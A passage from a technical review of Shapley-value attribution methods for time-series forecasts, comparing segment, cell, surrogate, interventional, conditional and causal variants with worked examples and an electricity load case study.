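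Nayebi and colleagues count it as an advantage that opposite values in neighbouring time steps cancel within a window, because together they often amount to nothing. That is reasonable when the values are noise, but a mistake when the model responds to how fast load is rising, since a rise shows up as opposite contributions from neighbouring hours. The dynamic version also misses this pattern, because a window with a small total never reaches the threshold for splitting. The right threshold also varies between forecasts. The fixed-length versions use the same window length for a variable that changes every minute and one that changes once a day.

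There is no standard way to divide a series into segments. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight methods, including equal-length segments, and likewise spreads each segment's score over its time points. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) use the data to choose both the variable groups and the time segments. They measure linear and nonlinear dependence between each pair of variables in the training data and use it to cluster the variables into groups. For each forecast, they then cut each group's recent history where the distribution of values shifts. Each unit of explanation is one group of variables during one segment, such as price, trading volume and volatility during a market fall.

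Such groups describe joint movements well, but they cannot show which member mattered. Kim and Park report that their method beat five others on all four of their datasets in deletion tests, which remove the top-scoring inputs and measure how much the model's output or accuracy changes. On artificial data with known patterns, it recovered the relevant region 24.4 per cent better than the next best method. Zhao and colleagues got a much worse result for groups in a test where only two of eight variables mattered, each for three time steps. The groups could not separate the relevant variables from the others, and the method took 64 seconds, compared with half a second for scoring every cell. The two findings are compatible because each team tested on patterns that suited the units of its own method.

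### Named features of a surrogate model

People who run a business tend to think in terms such as "the average of the past six weeks" or "the week before a holiday", which may not be inputs to the model. In *TsSHAP*, Raykar, Jati and colleagues (2023) explain forecasts in those terms with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. They take the original model's forecasts at many past dates and train XGBoost to reproduce them from readable features: lags, rolling averages, dates, holidays and trends. They then use TreeSHAP to explain the surrogate.

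The results were sensible where the right answer was known. For a forecaster that copies the sales of jeans from 52 weeks earlier, the top feature was sales 52 weeks earlier. For a six-week moving average, it was the mean of the past six weeks. The surrogate's error grew with the complexity of the forecaster, although complex forecasters are the ones that most need explaining. Even a close imitation can rely on different information, so its SHAP scores can't establish which features the original model uses. If the original model uses the load seven days ago, a surrogate could produce similar forecasts from the day of the week, and SHAP would attribute the forecasts to the day of the week.

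### Scoring every cell

TempShap, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps all the cells separate. It removes a cell by setting it to the variable's training average. Its other main difference from ordinary SHAP is the payoff, the quantity that the method divides among the units. In the previous section the payoff was the forecast. In TempShap it is the negative squared error,

$$v(S) = -(y - \hat{y}_S)^2$$

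where $y$ is the value that actually occurred and $\hat{y}_S$ is the forecast when only the cells in coalition $S$ keep their values. A positive score means that the cell made the forecast more accurate, and a negative score means that it made it less accurate.

The load and holiday example shows how the two payoffs differ. The model forecast 50 GW with neither input, 56 with load alone, 37 with the holiday alone and 42 with both. The table gives the scores for two possible outcomes.

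| Actual load | Payoff | Score of yesterday's load | Score of the holiday marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 GW | Forecast | +5.5 GW | −13.5 GW |
| 44 GW | Negative squared error | −31.5 GW² | +63.5 GW² |
| 60 GW | Forecast | +5.5 GW | −13.5 GW |
| 60 GW | Negative squared error | +144.5 GW² | −368.5 GW² |

The 42 GW forecast and its SHAP values stay the same whatever happens later, but the scores based on error change sign with the outcome. The holiday marker reduces the error if load turns out to be 44 GW and increases it if load reaches 60 GW, perhaps because the factories stayed open. An operator who asks in the morning why the forecast is low needs the forecast as the payoff, and could not compute the other scores before the day is over. Squared error is a suitable payoff for reviewing afterwards which inputs made the forecasts better or worse.

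TempShap estimates the scores by permutation sampling and, like the SHAP package, runs through each random order forwards and then backwards. Each pass takes 337 runs of the Jena model. Every run forecasts all 24 hours ahead, so the same runs give separate scores for each forecast hour. For a linear forecaster, the squared error contains no interaction of more than two cells, so one pair of forward and backward passes gives exact scores. For other models, Zhao and colleagues used 32 pairs, or 21,568 runs for each forecast they explained.

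Two profiles per variable summarize the scores. The lag profile is the average absolute score at each position in the input window, over many forecasts and all forecast hours. The horizon profile is the average absolute score at each step ahead. Neither profile shows whether the variable helped or hurt.

### How well the cell scores hold up

Zhao and colleagues checked the lag profile on artificial data in which the target depended on one variable around position 9 of a 24-step window and on another around position 17, counting the oldest step as 0. The estimated profiles were centred at 9.4 and 16.4. *PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025), a rival method, makes small local changes to the input and records how the forecast changes, without forming coalitions. With a similar number of model runs, it placed the centres at 9.4 and 15.2. WindowSHAP, which scored blocks of time for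 all variables together, could not separate the two signals. In another test, the effect of a variable shrank by 15 per cent with each step ahead, and the horizon profile reproduced the decline.

Both of TempShap's estimates are too close to the middle of the window, 11.5, as one would expect if the average includes small scores for irrelevant cells. This makes the centre of a profile a weak summary for real data. Across nine combinations of dataset and model, the centres lay between 11.4 and 14.3, and most profiles were nearly flat. An analyst who saw only a centre of 12 could wrongly conclude that the model relied on data from half a day earlier.

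Another test used two noisy copies of the same signal, with a correlation of 0.98. Their joint value is the increase in squared error when the model loses both. Removing one input at a time attributed only 50 per cent of this value to the pair, while TempShap attributed 104 per cent. If the model gives each copy half the weight, losing one removes half the signal and causes a quarter of the increase in squared error, so the two copies' individual values add up to half the joint value. When the correlation was only 0.20, the results were too variable to tell the two methods apart.

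The figure of 104 per cent depends on the unit being scored. When whole variables were the units, the same pair received 347 per cent of its joint value. The scores of all inputs must add up to the total, but a pair's combined score need not equal the error caused by removing only that pair. Removing a variable's whole history while keeping its near-copy also gives the model data unlike any in its training set.

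Real data has no known answer to check against, so Zhao and colleagues used a deletion test. They replaced cells with their averages, highest score first, and measured how quickly accuracy fell on other forecasts. Across three datasets, three kinds of model and three training runs of each, TempShap's ranking did better than that of *PAX-TS* in 24 of 27 runs. This advantage depended on the sign of the scores. When cells were ranked by absolute score, TempShap did better in only 14 of the 27 runs.

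The advantage disappeared when deleted cells were replaced with values that were likely given the remaining ones (conditional imputation). TempShap's ranking then won only 3 of the 27 runs against PAX-TS, and ranking by absolute score did best. The imputation worked poorly for one dataset, but leaving that dataset out did not restore the advantage. TempShap computes its scores by setting cells to their averages, so a test that deletes cells in the same way favours it. The 24 wins are good evidence about how a model behaves when cells are set to their averages, but they provide little evidence that the ranking identifies information the model cannot recover from neighbouring hours.

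### The relevance of each lag over a test period

Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (July 2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, also use squared error but address the broader question of which lags of a single series make a model accurate over a whole test period. The payoff of a coalition of lags is how much it reduces mean squared error compared with forecasts that set every lag to the series average. They replace any lag missing from a coalition with the model's own one-step forecast. They then divide each lag's result by the total to get its share of the improvement.

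This measure averages signed scores over dates, whereas TempShap's profiles average absolute scores. A lag that lowers the error on half of the dates and raises it equally on the rest would have no relevance by this measure but a high peak in TempShap's profiles. The signed average is better for deciding whether to keep a lag, while the absolute average better shows whether the model's accuracy on individual days depends on it.

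Cardenas and colleagues also define a version based on squared changes in the forecast, which does not use the outcome. The two versions can disagree because a model can respond to a lag without becoming much more accurate. For a standard seasonal model of monthly airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, both gave high relevance to lags 1, 12 and 13, but the version based on forecast changes also gave some to lag 9. Their simplest measure replaces one lag at a time with a prediction from the other lags, so it has the same weakness as one-at-a-time removal when lags carry the same information.

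In a simulated series with coefficients of 0.4, 0 and −0.5 on its first three lags, the measure gave lags 1 and 3 high relevance and lag 2 almost none, for both a classical model and a neural network. This test is easier than it looks because the series' autocorrelation at lag 2 is only about −0.04, so an ordinary correlation plot would also have shown almost nothing there. In a more demanding nonlinear simulation, the measure identified the three correct lags in a neural network. It fills gaps with the model's own forecasts, which works only if those forecasts are good, and Cardenas and colleagues warn that a poor model can produce misleading relevance.

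### One forecast hour or the whole day

An hourly forecast for the next 24 hours consists of 24 numbers, each with its own SHAP values. To explain the day's total, the analyst can add up each input's hourly values, because SHAP values are linear in the model's output. An input that adds 100 MW at 7 a.m. and subtracts 100 MW at 2 p.m. then contributes nothing to the total, although it changes the shape of the day. To explain the day's peak, the analyst has to recalculate the SHAP values with the maximum of the 24 forecasts as the output, because the peak is not a sum of the hourly forecasts.

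Raykar and colleagues use the term semi-local for an explanation that covers a stretch of the horizon, such as the next four weeks of sales. Such an explanation is convenient for planning, but the ranking of inputs may change within the stretch. In one of Zhao and colleagues' neural networks for Jena, the ranking of variables by cumulative importance did not settle until 16 hours ahead. In a network that forecasts the oil temperature of an electrical transformer, the ranking was stable from the first hour, so the first hour's ranking could stand in for the whole day's.

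### Matching the unit to the question

A good rule is to use the largest unit that still separates explanations that would lead the reader to different actions. An operator deciding whether to check the weather feed or the load meter needs one score per variable, and hourly scores would only add noise and computation. An operator who suspects that one faulty reading distorted the forecast needs a score for each variable at each hour, at least for the suspect hours.

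| Question | Unit | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Did temperature or past load move the forecast? | Whole variable | When it mattered |
| Which past event raised the alarm? | Time step, with older steps pooled | Which variable mattered |
| Was it last week's level or yesterday's shock? | Window of one variable | The hour, and effects that cancel |
| Did several variables shift together? | Group of variables in a segment | Which member mattered |
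| Did a reading at a particular hour matter? | Cell | Joint patterns, spread over many small scores |
| Did a rolling average or a holiday matter? | Feature of a surrogate | Whether the original model uses it |

The wording of the question also determines the other two choices. To answer "Why is the forecast for 6 p.m. so high?", an analyst would use the forecast at that hour as the payoff. For "Which inputs made last month's forecasts worse?", the payoff would be the squared error over the month. It is best to fix all three choices before looking at any scores, because an analyst who tries several units can usually find one that supports a favourite explanation. The same pair of variables got 104 per cent of its joint value with one unit and 347 per cent with another.

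## Choosing how to remove an input that is correlated with its neighbours

Some forecasting networks accept missing inputs, but most models need a value for every input, so the analyst has to replace each one they remove. The choice of replacement matters most when inputs are correlated, as neighbouring lags are. Interventional SHAP would replace a removed 6 p.m. load with the 6 p.m. load from any past day, while conditional SHAP would use a value that is likely given the load at 5 p.m.

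Write $x_S$ for the actual values of the inputs kept and $X_{\bar S}$ for the random stand-ins for the others. The forecast assigned to coalition $S$ is then one of two averages:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Interventional SHAP, which many papers call "marginal", averages over all the background data. Conditional SHAP averages only over situations in which the kept inputs had their actual values. For each calculation, interventional SHAP takes all the replacement values from the same past observation, so they fit each other but may not fit the kept inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two averages agree only when the inputs are independent of each other, which lags of a load series never are.

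### Two lags, three explanations

Suppose a model forecasts the next value of a series as 0.8 times the latest value, $x_2$. It also receives the value before that, $x_1$, but gives it no weight. In the data, $x_2$ averages 0.9 times $x_1$, and both have a mean of zero. Today $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1.5$, so the forecast is 1.2, compared with a reference forecast of zero.

| Inputs kept | Interventional average | Conditional average |
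|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1.44 |
| $x_2$ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The methods differ only in the second row. When the analyst keeps only $x_1$, interventional SHAP draws $x_2$ from all the data, where it averages zero. Conditional SHAP draws $x_2$ from cases with $x_1 = 2$, where it averages 1.8, which gives a forecast of 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44.

In interventional SHAP, adding $x_1$ never changes the forecast, so $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1.2. In conditional SHAP, $x_1$ changes the forecast by 1.44 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so it gets the average, 0.72. The latest value, $x_2$, changes the forecast by 1.2 if it is added first and by 1.2 − 1.44 = −0.24 if it is added second, so it gets 0.48.

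A third method uses only one of these two orders. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the symmetry axiom, keeps the other three, and lets the analyst choose which orders to include. If older values always come first, $x_1$ gets 1.44 and $x_2$ gets −0.24.

| Version | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1.2 | Which inputs did the equation use to reach 1.2? |
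| Conditional | 0.72 | 0.48 | How much does learning each value change the expected forecast, averaged over both orders? |
| Asymmetric, oldest first | 1.44 | −0.24 | How did the expected forecast change as the values came in? |

All three explanations add up to 1.2. The negative score in the last row can mislead a reader, because the latest value is above average and has a positive weight in the equation. The score is negative because an observer who had seen $x_1 = 2$ would have expected 1.8, and the actual value was 1.5. This shortfall lowered the forecast by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

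The opposite order, with the newest value first, gives the newest value 1.2 and the older one 0, because the older value adds no information about this forecast once the newest is known. A forecaster deciding how much history to feed into a model could use this order to see where further lags stop helping. With 24 lags, a complete time order also needs only 25 coalitions instead of 16.8 million.

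Frye and colleagues tried the oldest-first order on a neural network that recognises epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. The asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary SHAP values varied by less than a factor of ten across the recording. As a check, they trained separate networks on only the first part of each recording, and their accuracy closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values. The later steps therefore add little once the first 25 are known. Each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of a longer signal, so the early steps have high values because they come first in the order, not necessarily because the original network relies mainly on them. The comparison with ordinary SHAP also doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because the ordinary values used interventional stand-ins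 and the asymmetric ones used conditional stand-ins.

### The case for each method

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend interventional SHAP by distinguishing a program's inputs from the real quantities they describe. Yesterday's load and today's load are linked in the world, but an engineer can change the program's field for yesterday's load without changing the other fields. To measure one field's effect on the output, one should therefore set that field and leave the others at their usual values, as the interventional average does. This requires no knowledge of causal relationships outside the program.

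They object to conditional SHAP mainly because it credits inputs that the model never uses. In their example, two inputs are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model copies the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average, and conditional SHAP gives each input 0.25. This doesn't breach the dummy-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the values of coalitions and not to the model's code. If the first input is unknown, learning that the second is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1.

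Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead treat a coalition's value as the best estimate of the forecast given only the inputs kept. Under squared error, the best estimate is the conditional average. In simulations with strongly correlated inputs, standard KernelSHAP, which uses interventional stand-ins, was further from the true values than the conditional estimators were. However, Aas and colleagues defined the true values as the conditional ones, so the simulations show which methods compute conditional SHAP accurately, but they don't establish whether conditional SHAP is the right thing to compute.

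*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice depends on the use, and supports this with two experiments. The first used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the inputs by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This nearly follows from arithmetic, because in a linear model the interventional value measures exactly the change that each replacement makes. The result still matters to anyone who wants to know which field of a form drove a decision.

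The second experiment used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activities plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few inputs from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped. An Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs, did about as well with interventional SHAP. Tuning and fitting it took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. A forecaster who wants to know which lags are informative may likewise do better to fit a different model than to compute a more elaborate explanation of the first one.

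Conditional values also depend on which inputs the analyst lists. In a model of five-year mortality fitted to health-survey data, listing body mass index gave it credit, although the model did not include it, and reduced the credit for the other inputs. Similarly, if the analyst leaves the unused lag $x_1$ out of the explanation, the credit for the other lag, $x_2$, rises from 0.48 to 1.2. Crediting unused inputs can help when someone suspects that a model relies on stand-ins for an attribute it is not supposed to use, though a table of correlations would often show this too. It is a risk when two series are correlated only because both have a trend, since conditional SHAP may then credit an unrelated covariate.

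Interventional SHAP is the better default for an operator tracing an odd forecast back to a faulty input. Conditional SHAP suits an analyst who wants to know what can be inferred about the forecast from recent values and accepts that some credit will go to values the model never used.

### Inputs that never occur together

The main weakness of interventional SHAP is that it can run the model on impossible combinations of inputs. Frye and colleagues give an example from census data, in which a person who has never married is paired with the relationship status "husband". In a load forecast, the combination might include a Sunday's load at 5 p.m. and a Tuesday's at 6 p.m. The training data contain no such evening, so the model's output for it may not be sensible.

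A small change to the two-lag example shows how much this can matter. Let $x_2$ now equal $0.9x_1$ exactly, so that $x_1 = 2$ always comes with $x_2 = 1.8$ and the forecast is 1.44. Then add a term to the model:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 0.8x_2 + 0.5\,(x_2 - 0.9x_1) = 1.3x_2 - 0.45x_1$$

The term in brackets is always zero on real data, so the old and new models make identical forecasts, and we could not distinguish them by testing on past data. Interventional SHAP uses the coefficients, so it gives (0, 1.44) for the old model and (−0.45 × 2, 1.3 × 1.8) = (−0.9, 2.34) for the new one. If the added term had a weight of 10 instead of 0.5, the values would be −18 and 19.44, although the forecast would still be 1.44. Conditional SHAP gives (0.72, 0.72) in every case, because either input alone determines the forecast.

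Real lags are rarely exact multiples of each other, but when they nearly are, two models with almost the same accuracy can have very different interventional SHAP values. An analyst who retrains a model and sees the credit move from one lag to the next should first check whether the forecasts changed too.

Still, if a meter failed and reported $x_2 = 0$ when $x_1 = 2$, the new model would forecast −0.9, while the old one would forecast 0. Conditional SHAP cannot reveal this difference because it uses only combinations that occur in the data. Whether an explanation should include "impossible" inputs therefore depends partly on how much the operator trusts the data feed.

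### A test of attribution methods from July 2026

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) turns these two complaints into conditions that an explanation should meet:

- On-manifold evaluation: two models that agree on all data that can occur must get the same attributions.
- Conditional separation: an input must get zero if it tells us nothing more about the forecast once all the other inputs are known.

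The paper tests them with three linear models of two successive values. The first does not use the older value, the second does, and the third contains it only in a term that is always zero on real data, like the one added above. A method that meets both conditions should give the older value a score of zero in the first and third models and a score above zero in the second.

| Method | Ignores older value | Uses older value | Uses it only in a term that is always zero |
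|---|---|---|---|
| Required score | 0 | Above 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP get the first two models right and fail on the third. ShapTime, another adaptation of SHAP to time series, gives the older value a large score even when the model ignores it. KernelSHAP's scores match the formula for linear models. The paper's gradient tests imply that the older value has a coefficient of 0.5 in the second model and −0.25 in the third. If that value is standard normal, its average absolute size is about 0.8, so the average absolute SHAP values should be 0.40 and 0.20. KernelSHAP therefore reported the coefficients correctly, and it fails on the third model only because the test is set up so that the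 older value's coefficient there should not count.

The last three methods in the table have the opposite problem. None of them wrongly credits the older value, but when the model does use it, FIT and WinIT still give it zero and Dynamask gives it only 0.01. FIT removes an observation by drawing a replacement from a learned model of what is likely given the rest, then measures how far the predicted distribution shifts. WinIT does the same but adds up the effects on later predictions over a window. Dynamask learns a mask that marks which inputs matter and replaces the others with smoothed versions of the series. The paper calls this family the most promising starting point because its replacement values are realistic. The scores are weak support for that view, since a method that always gave zero would have done as well as FIT and WinIT.

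The paper also states a theorem that, for some model and some data, SHAP implies a direct link from an input to the forecast that the model does not have. The proof sketch uses a model that does not depend on the older value, and the paper claims that both marginal (interventional) and conditional SHAP give that value a nonzero score. This is true of conditional SHAP, as the 0.72 in the two-lag example shows, but false for interventional SHAP. An input that the model does not use cannot change any interventional average, so its score is exactly zero, and the paper's own table lists 0.00 for KernelSHAP on this model.

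The full argument in the appendix relies on the average forecast given the older value, $E[f \mid x_1]$. The paper calls this "marginal conditioning", but it is a conditional average and does not appear in interventional SHAP. The theorem can still be proved for interventional SHAP by using the third model, where the method credits a link that makes no difference on real data. So conditional SHAP fails the separation condition, and interventional SHAP fails the on-manifold evaluation condition.

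In the third model, if $x_2$ is an exact multiple of $x_1$, each value determines the other, so neither adds information once the other is known. Read literally, conditional separation then requires a score of zero for both. But the forecast in the example is 1.44 above its reference, so scores that add up to that difference cannot both be zero. An analyst has to give up either conditional separation or the adding-up property. The paper treats the newer value as a real influence in this case, which its own definition does not support.

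### What causal Shapley values add

Conditional SHAP credits the older value because it is associated with the newer one, whatever the reason for the association. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the reason. Their value function is

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

The $do$ means that someone sets the kept quantities from outside instead of observing them. Janzing and colleagues apply this notation to the fields of a program, where setting one field never affects another, while Heskes and colleagues apply it to the world, where setting one quantity may change others.

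The two-lag data are consistent with more than one causal explanation. The older value may drive the newer one, as the water level in a reservoir today largely determines the level tomorrow. In that case, setting $x_1$ to 2 raises the expected $x_2$ to 1.8, and the causal values are (0.72, 0.48), the same as the conditional ones. Something else may instead drive both values. Setting $x_1$ then doesn't change $x_2$, and the causal values are (0, 1.2), the same as the interventional ones. Hourly electricity load is probably closer to the second case, because the weather and people's routines raise demand at both 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. Both explanations imply the same correlation, so the analyst can't tell from past data which is right and has to decide between them.

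Causal values can also separate direct from indirect effects. In the reservoir case, the 0.72 for the older value is entirely indirect, because that value affects the forecast only through the newer one. The 0.48 for the newer value is entirely direct. This partly answers the complaint about unused inputs, because a reader can see that the older value gets credit even though the model does not use it directly.

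Heskes and colleagues illustrate the benefit of causal values by forecasting bicycle rentals from season and temperature, using a model whose forecasts barely depend on the season. They compare an autumn day and a winter day, both at 13 °C. Interventional SHAP gives the two forecasts the same explanation, but the causal values differ because 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn.

An analyst can combine causal averages with a fixed order. For the reservoir, putting the oldest input first again gives (1.44, −0.24). Heskes and colleagues suggest that people who explain a chain of events often put most of the credit or blame on its root cause, which would favour this version. A drawback is that fixing the order can change the values even when the inputs are independent. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent on-off signals is on, and 0 otherwise. When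 the output is 1, ordinary SHAP gives each signal 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first signal precedes the second, the values become 0 and 0.5, although neither the model nor the data has changed.

### Estimating conditional values for forecasts

The interventional average can be computed using only values copied from past observations. The conditional average requires an estimate of which values the removed inputs tend to take when the kept ones have particular values, and there may be no past day that matches exactly. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe *shapr*, an R package with a Python version, which offers a range of ways to estimate the conditional average.

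The fastest assumes that all inputs together follow a normal distribution. For two inputs, the expected value of the removed one is then

$$E[X_2 \mid x_1] = \mu_2 + \frac{\text{Cov}(X_1, X_2)}{\text{Var}(X_1)}\,(x_1 - \mu_1)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means. The fraction is the 0.9 of the example. The program draws stand-ins around this expected value, runs the model on each and averages the results. A variant, the Gaussian copula, keeps each input's own distribution and uses the normal distribution only for the links between inputs.

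Another approach takes values for the removed inputs from the training observations, giving more weight to those whose kept inputs are closer to today's. The bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A small bandwidth makes the average erratic because it depends on a few close matches. If the bandwidth is large, distant observations count almost as much as near ones, and the result drifts towards interventional SHAP. In the two-lag example, the credit for $x_1$ would fall from 0.72 towards 0, but the output would still be labelled "conditional".

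*shapr* can also fit a regression that predicts the model's forecast from the kept inputs alone, without using stand-ins. In the example, regressing $0.8x_2$ on $x_1$ gives a slope of 0.72, so the fitted value at $x_1 = 2$ is 1.44, as required. The analyst can fit a single regression for all coalitions or a separate one for each, though separate regressions soon become impractical as inputs are added. Jullum and colleagues warn against path-dependent TreeSHAP, a seemingly easier method that is meant to estimate conditional values but is often badly biased.

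The package's function for explaining forecasts is *explain_forecast*. The user supplies the series, any covariates, the number of lags to explain and the horizon, and the function reuses one model of the inputs for every step ahead. In the package's example, an autoregression with two lags forecasts daily temperature from a cold spell, with the series average of 15.3 degrees as the reference. One day ahead, the latest temperature contributes −5.98 and the one before it −4.67, which gives a forecast of about 4.7 degrees. Three days ahead, the contributions are −5.28 and −4.10. Temperatures on successive days are strongly correlated, so the second lag would get a sizeable share even if its coefficient were zero. Its large contribution therefore doesn't imply that the equation gives it nearly as much weight as the first lag.

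By default, the function avoids this problem by treating all lags of a variable as one unit. In the two-lag example, a unit containing both values gets 1.2 under every method in this section. With grouping, the choice of stand-in doesn't matter if the groups are unrelated, but it does if a covariate such as temperature is correlated with past load. In a second example, with wind speed added as a covariate, past temperature contributes −8.90 one day ahead and −8.59 two days ahead, while the contribution of wind speed doubles from −1.05 to −2.11. Any correlation between wind and temperature still affects how the method divides the contribution between them.

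### How estimation error changes the explanation

Errors in the conditional average move credit between inputs without affecting the total. Suppose the analyst estimates the link between the two lags as 0.8 instead of 0.9. The expected forecast given $x_1$ falls from 1.44 to 1.28, and the conditional values change from (0.72, 0.48) to (0.64, 0.56). The oldest-first values change twice as much, from (1.44, −0.24) to (1.28, −0.08), because they use a single order, while the conditional values average it with a second order that the error doesn't affect. Interventional SHAP does not use the link, so its values stay at (0, 1.2).

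The problem grows with the number of lags. Aas and colleagues found that the method based on similar past cases works well when it has to match only a few inputs, but that the normal distribution and the copula do better when there are more. They therefore used similar cases for coalitions of up to three inputs and a distribution for larger ones. With 24 lags, an input joins a coalition of three or fewer in only one sixth of the possible orders, so most of the result depends on the assumed distribution. Load data may fit a normal distribution badly, since working days and holidays form two separate clusters, and the average of the two is a level of demand that seldom occurs on either kind of day.

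*shapr* reports a score for choosing between estimators. The score is the squared difference between the model's forecast and the estimated average forecast given the inputs a coalition keeps, averaged over coalitions and forecasts. A lower score means a better estimate of the conditional average, and computing it doesn't require the true SHAP values. It can only rank estimators, though, because nobody knows the lowest possible score for a given dataset. It also measures error in the coalition averages, not in the SHAP values, where errors may partly cancel. A small difference in score is weak evidence that one estimator is better. In one of the package's examples, tuning the regression lowered the score from 1,392,003 to 1,367,885, but each figure had a standard deviation of more than 90,000.

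The score cannot be used to choose between interventional and conditional SHAP. The conditional average has the smallest squared error by definition, so interventional SHAP will tend to score worse on correlated data even when the analyst's question calls for it.

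## A full case: SHAP values for electricity load forecasts

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology ran two studies on the TransnetBW load data using models that can forecast with inputs missing, so they did not have to choose stand-ins. The April 2026 study explains forecasts from Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, networks that other teams had already trained. The SHAPformer study, which appeared in December 2025 and later in *Nature Communications*, introduces a network trained from the start to handle incomplete inputs.

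### Seven groups and 128 coalitions

Chronos-2 takes a sequence of past loads, with any covariates, and predicts the loads that follow. TabPFN-TS works on a table instead. Hoo, Müller and colleagues (*From Tables to Time*, 2025) built it on a network trained on millions of artificial tables. Each past hour is a row that holds the time, the covariates and the measured load. The network uses these rows as examples to estimate the load for tomorrow's rows. It has no lags as inputs, so past load affects the forecast only through the example rows.

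In their 2026 study, Hertel and colleagues divided the inputs into seven groups. Four are windows of past load: the last day, the six days before it, the three weeks before those, and everything older. The other three are the holiday marker, temperature and solar irradiance, each covering both the past and the day ahead. Seven groups form only 2⁷ = 128 coalitions, so all of them can be evaluated and the SHAP values contain no sampling error.

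The program withholds the oldest load from Chronos-2 by shortening the history. It marks later gaps as missing values, which the network sets to zero and flags to distinguish them from true readings of zero. For TabPFN-TS, the program deletes the rows for the missing hours. It leaves a withheld covariate out of either model entirely. *Explaining TabPFN*, a guide to the Shapley value software package shapiq, describes dropping an input from TabPFN as refitting the model without it, because fitting TabPFN only stores the example rows. The SHAP values therefore compare forecasts made with an input to forecasts made without it, whereas interventional SHAP replaces the input with other values.

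When every group is missing, the forecast is the average load of the previous 48 weeks for Chronos-2 and of the previous year for TabPFN-TS. Seven other coalitions contain covariates but no past load, so neither model has load values to learn from. Hertel and colleagues do not explain how they obtained forecasts in these cases. The omission matters because any given covariate joins before all four load windows in one fifth of the possible orders.

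### Accuracy and computing time

The table shows errors for 24-hour forecasts over the test year. The simple baseline copies the load from the last day of the same type (working day, Saturday, or Sunday and holiday).

| Model | Mean absolute error (MW) | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 325.9 | 5.24 |
| Transformer trained on one year | 213.4 | 3.32 |
| Transformer trained on 8.75 years | 150.2 | 2.34 |
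| TabPFN-TS, load only | 238.1 | 3.74 |
| TabPFN-TS with covariates | 163.2 | 2.55 |
| Chronos-2, load only | 214.0 | 3.40 |
| Chronos-2 with covariates | 156.2 | 2.44 |

With covariates, Chronos-2 came within 4 per cent of the Transformer trained on almost nine years of local data, and TabPFN-TS came within 9 per cent. The explanations are therefore of models that an operator might reasonably use.

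Explaining one forecast took 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and 367 seconds for TabPFN-TS. Explaining one forecast a day for a year would therefore take about half an hour with Chronos-2 and 37 hours with TabPFN-TS. For both models, each explanation took much less than 128 times as long as a full forecast, because the model has less data to process when inputs are withheld.

### Why past load gets most of the credit

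Hertel and colleagues added up the absolute SHAP values over the test year and converted them to shares.

| Input group | Chronos-2 (%) | TabPFN-TS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Load, last day | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| Load, days 2 to 7 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Load, weeks 2 to 4 | 23.4 | 18.7 |
| Load, older | 23.6 | 29.2 |
| Holiday marker | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Temperature | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Irradiance | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Past load accounts for 89 per cent of the total importance in Chronos-2 and 87 per cent in TabPFN-TS. The covariates account for the other 11 per cent in Chronos-2, but adding them cut its error by 27 per cent.

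Much of this difference comes from the reference forecast, which is the same average load for every hour. The SHAP values therefore have to account for the whole daily rise and fall in demand. Suppose the average is 7,000 MW, load at 6 p.m. is usually 8,500 MW, and a cold evening raises the forecast to 8,700 MW. If any one of the four load windows is enough to reveal the usual evening level, each gets a quarter of the 1,500 MW between the average and that level, or 375 MW. Temperature gets 200 MW, which is only 12 per cent of the 1,700 MW total, although it accounts for the entire difference from a normal evening. An operator who already knows the daily pattern would learn more from a reference forecast for the same hour and type of day.

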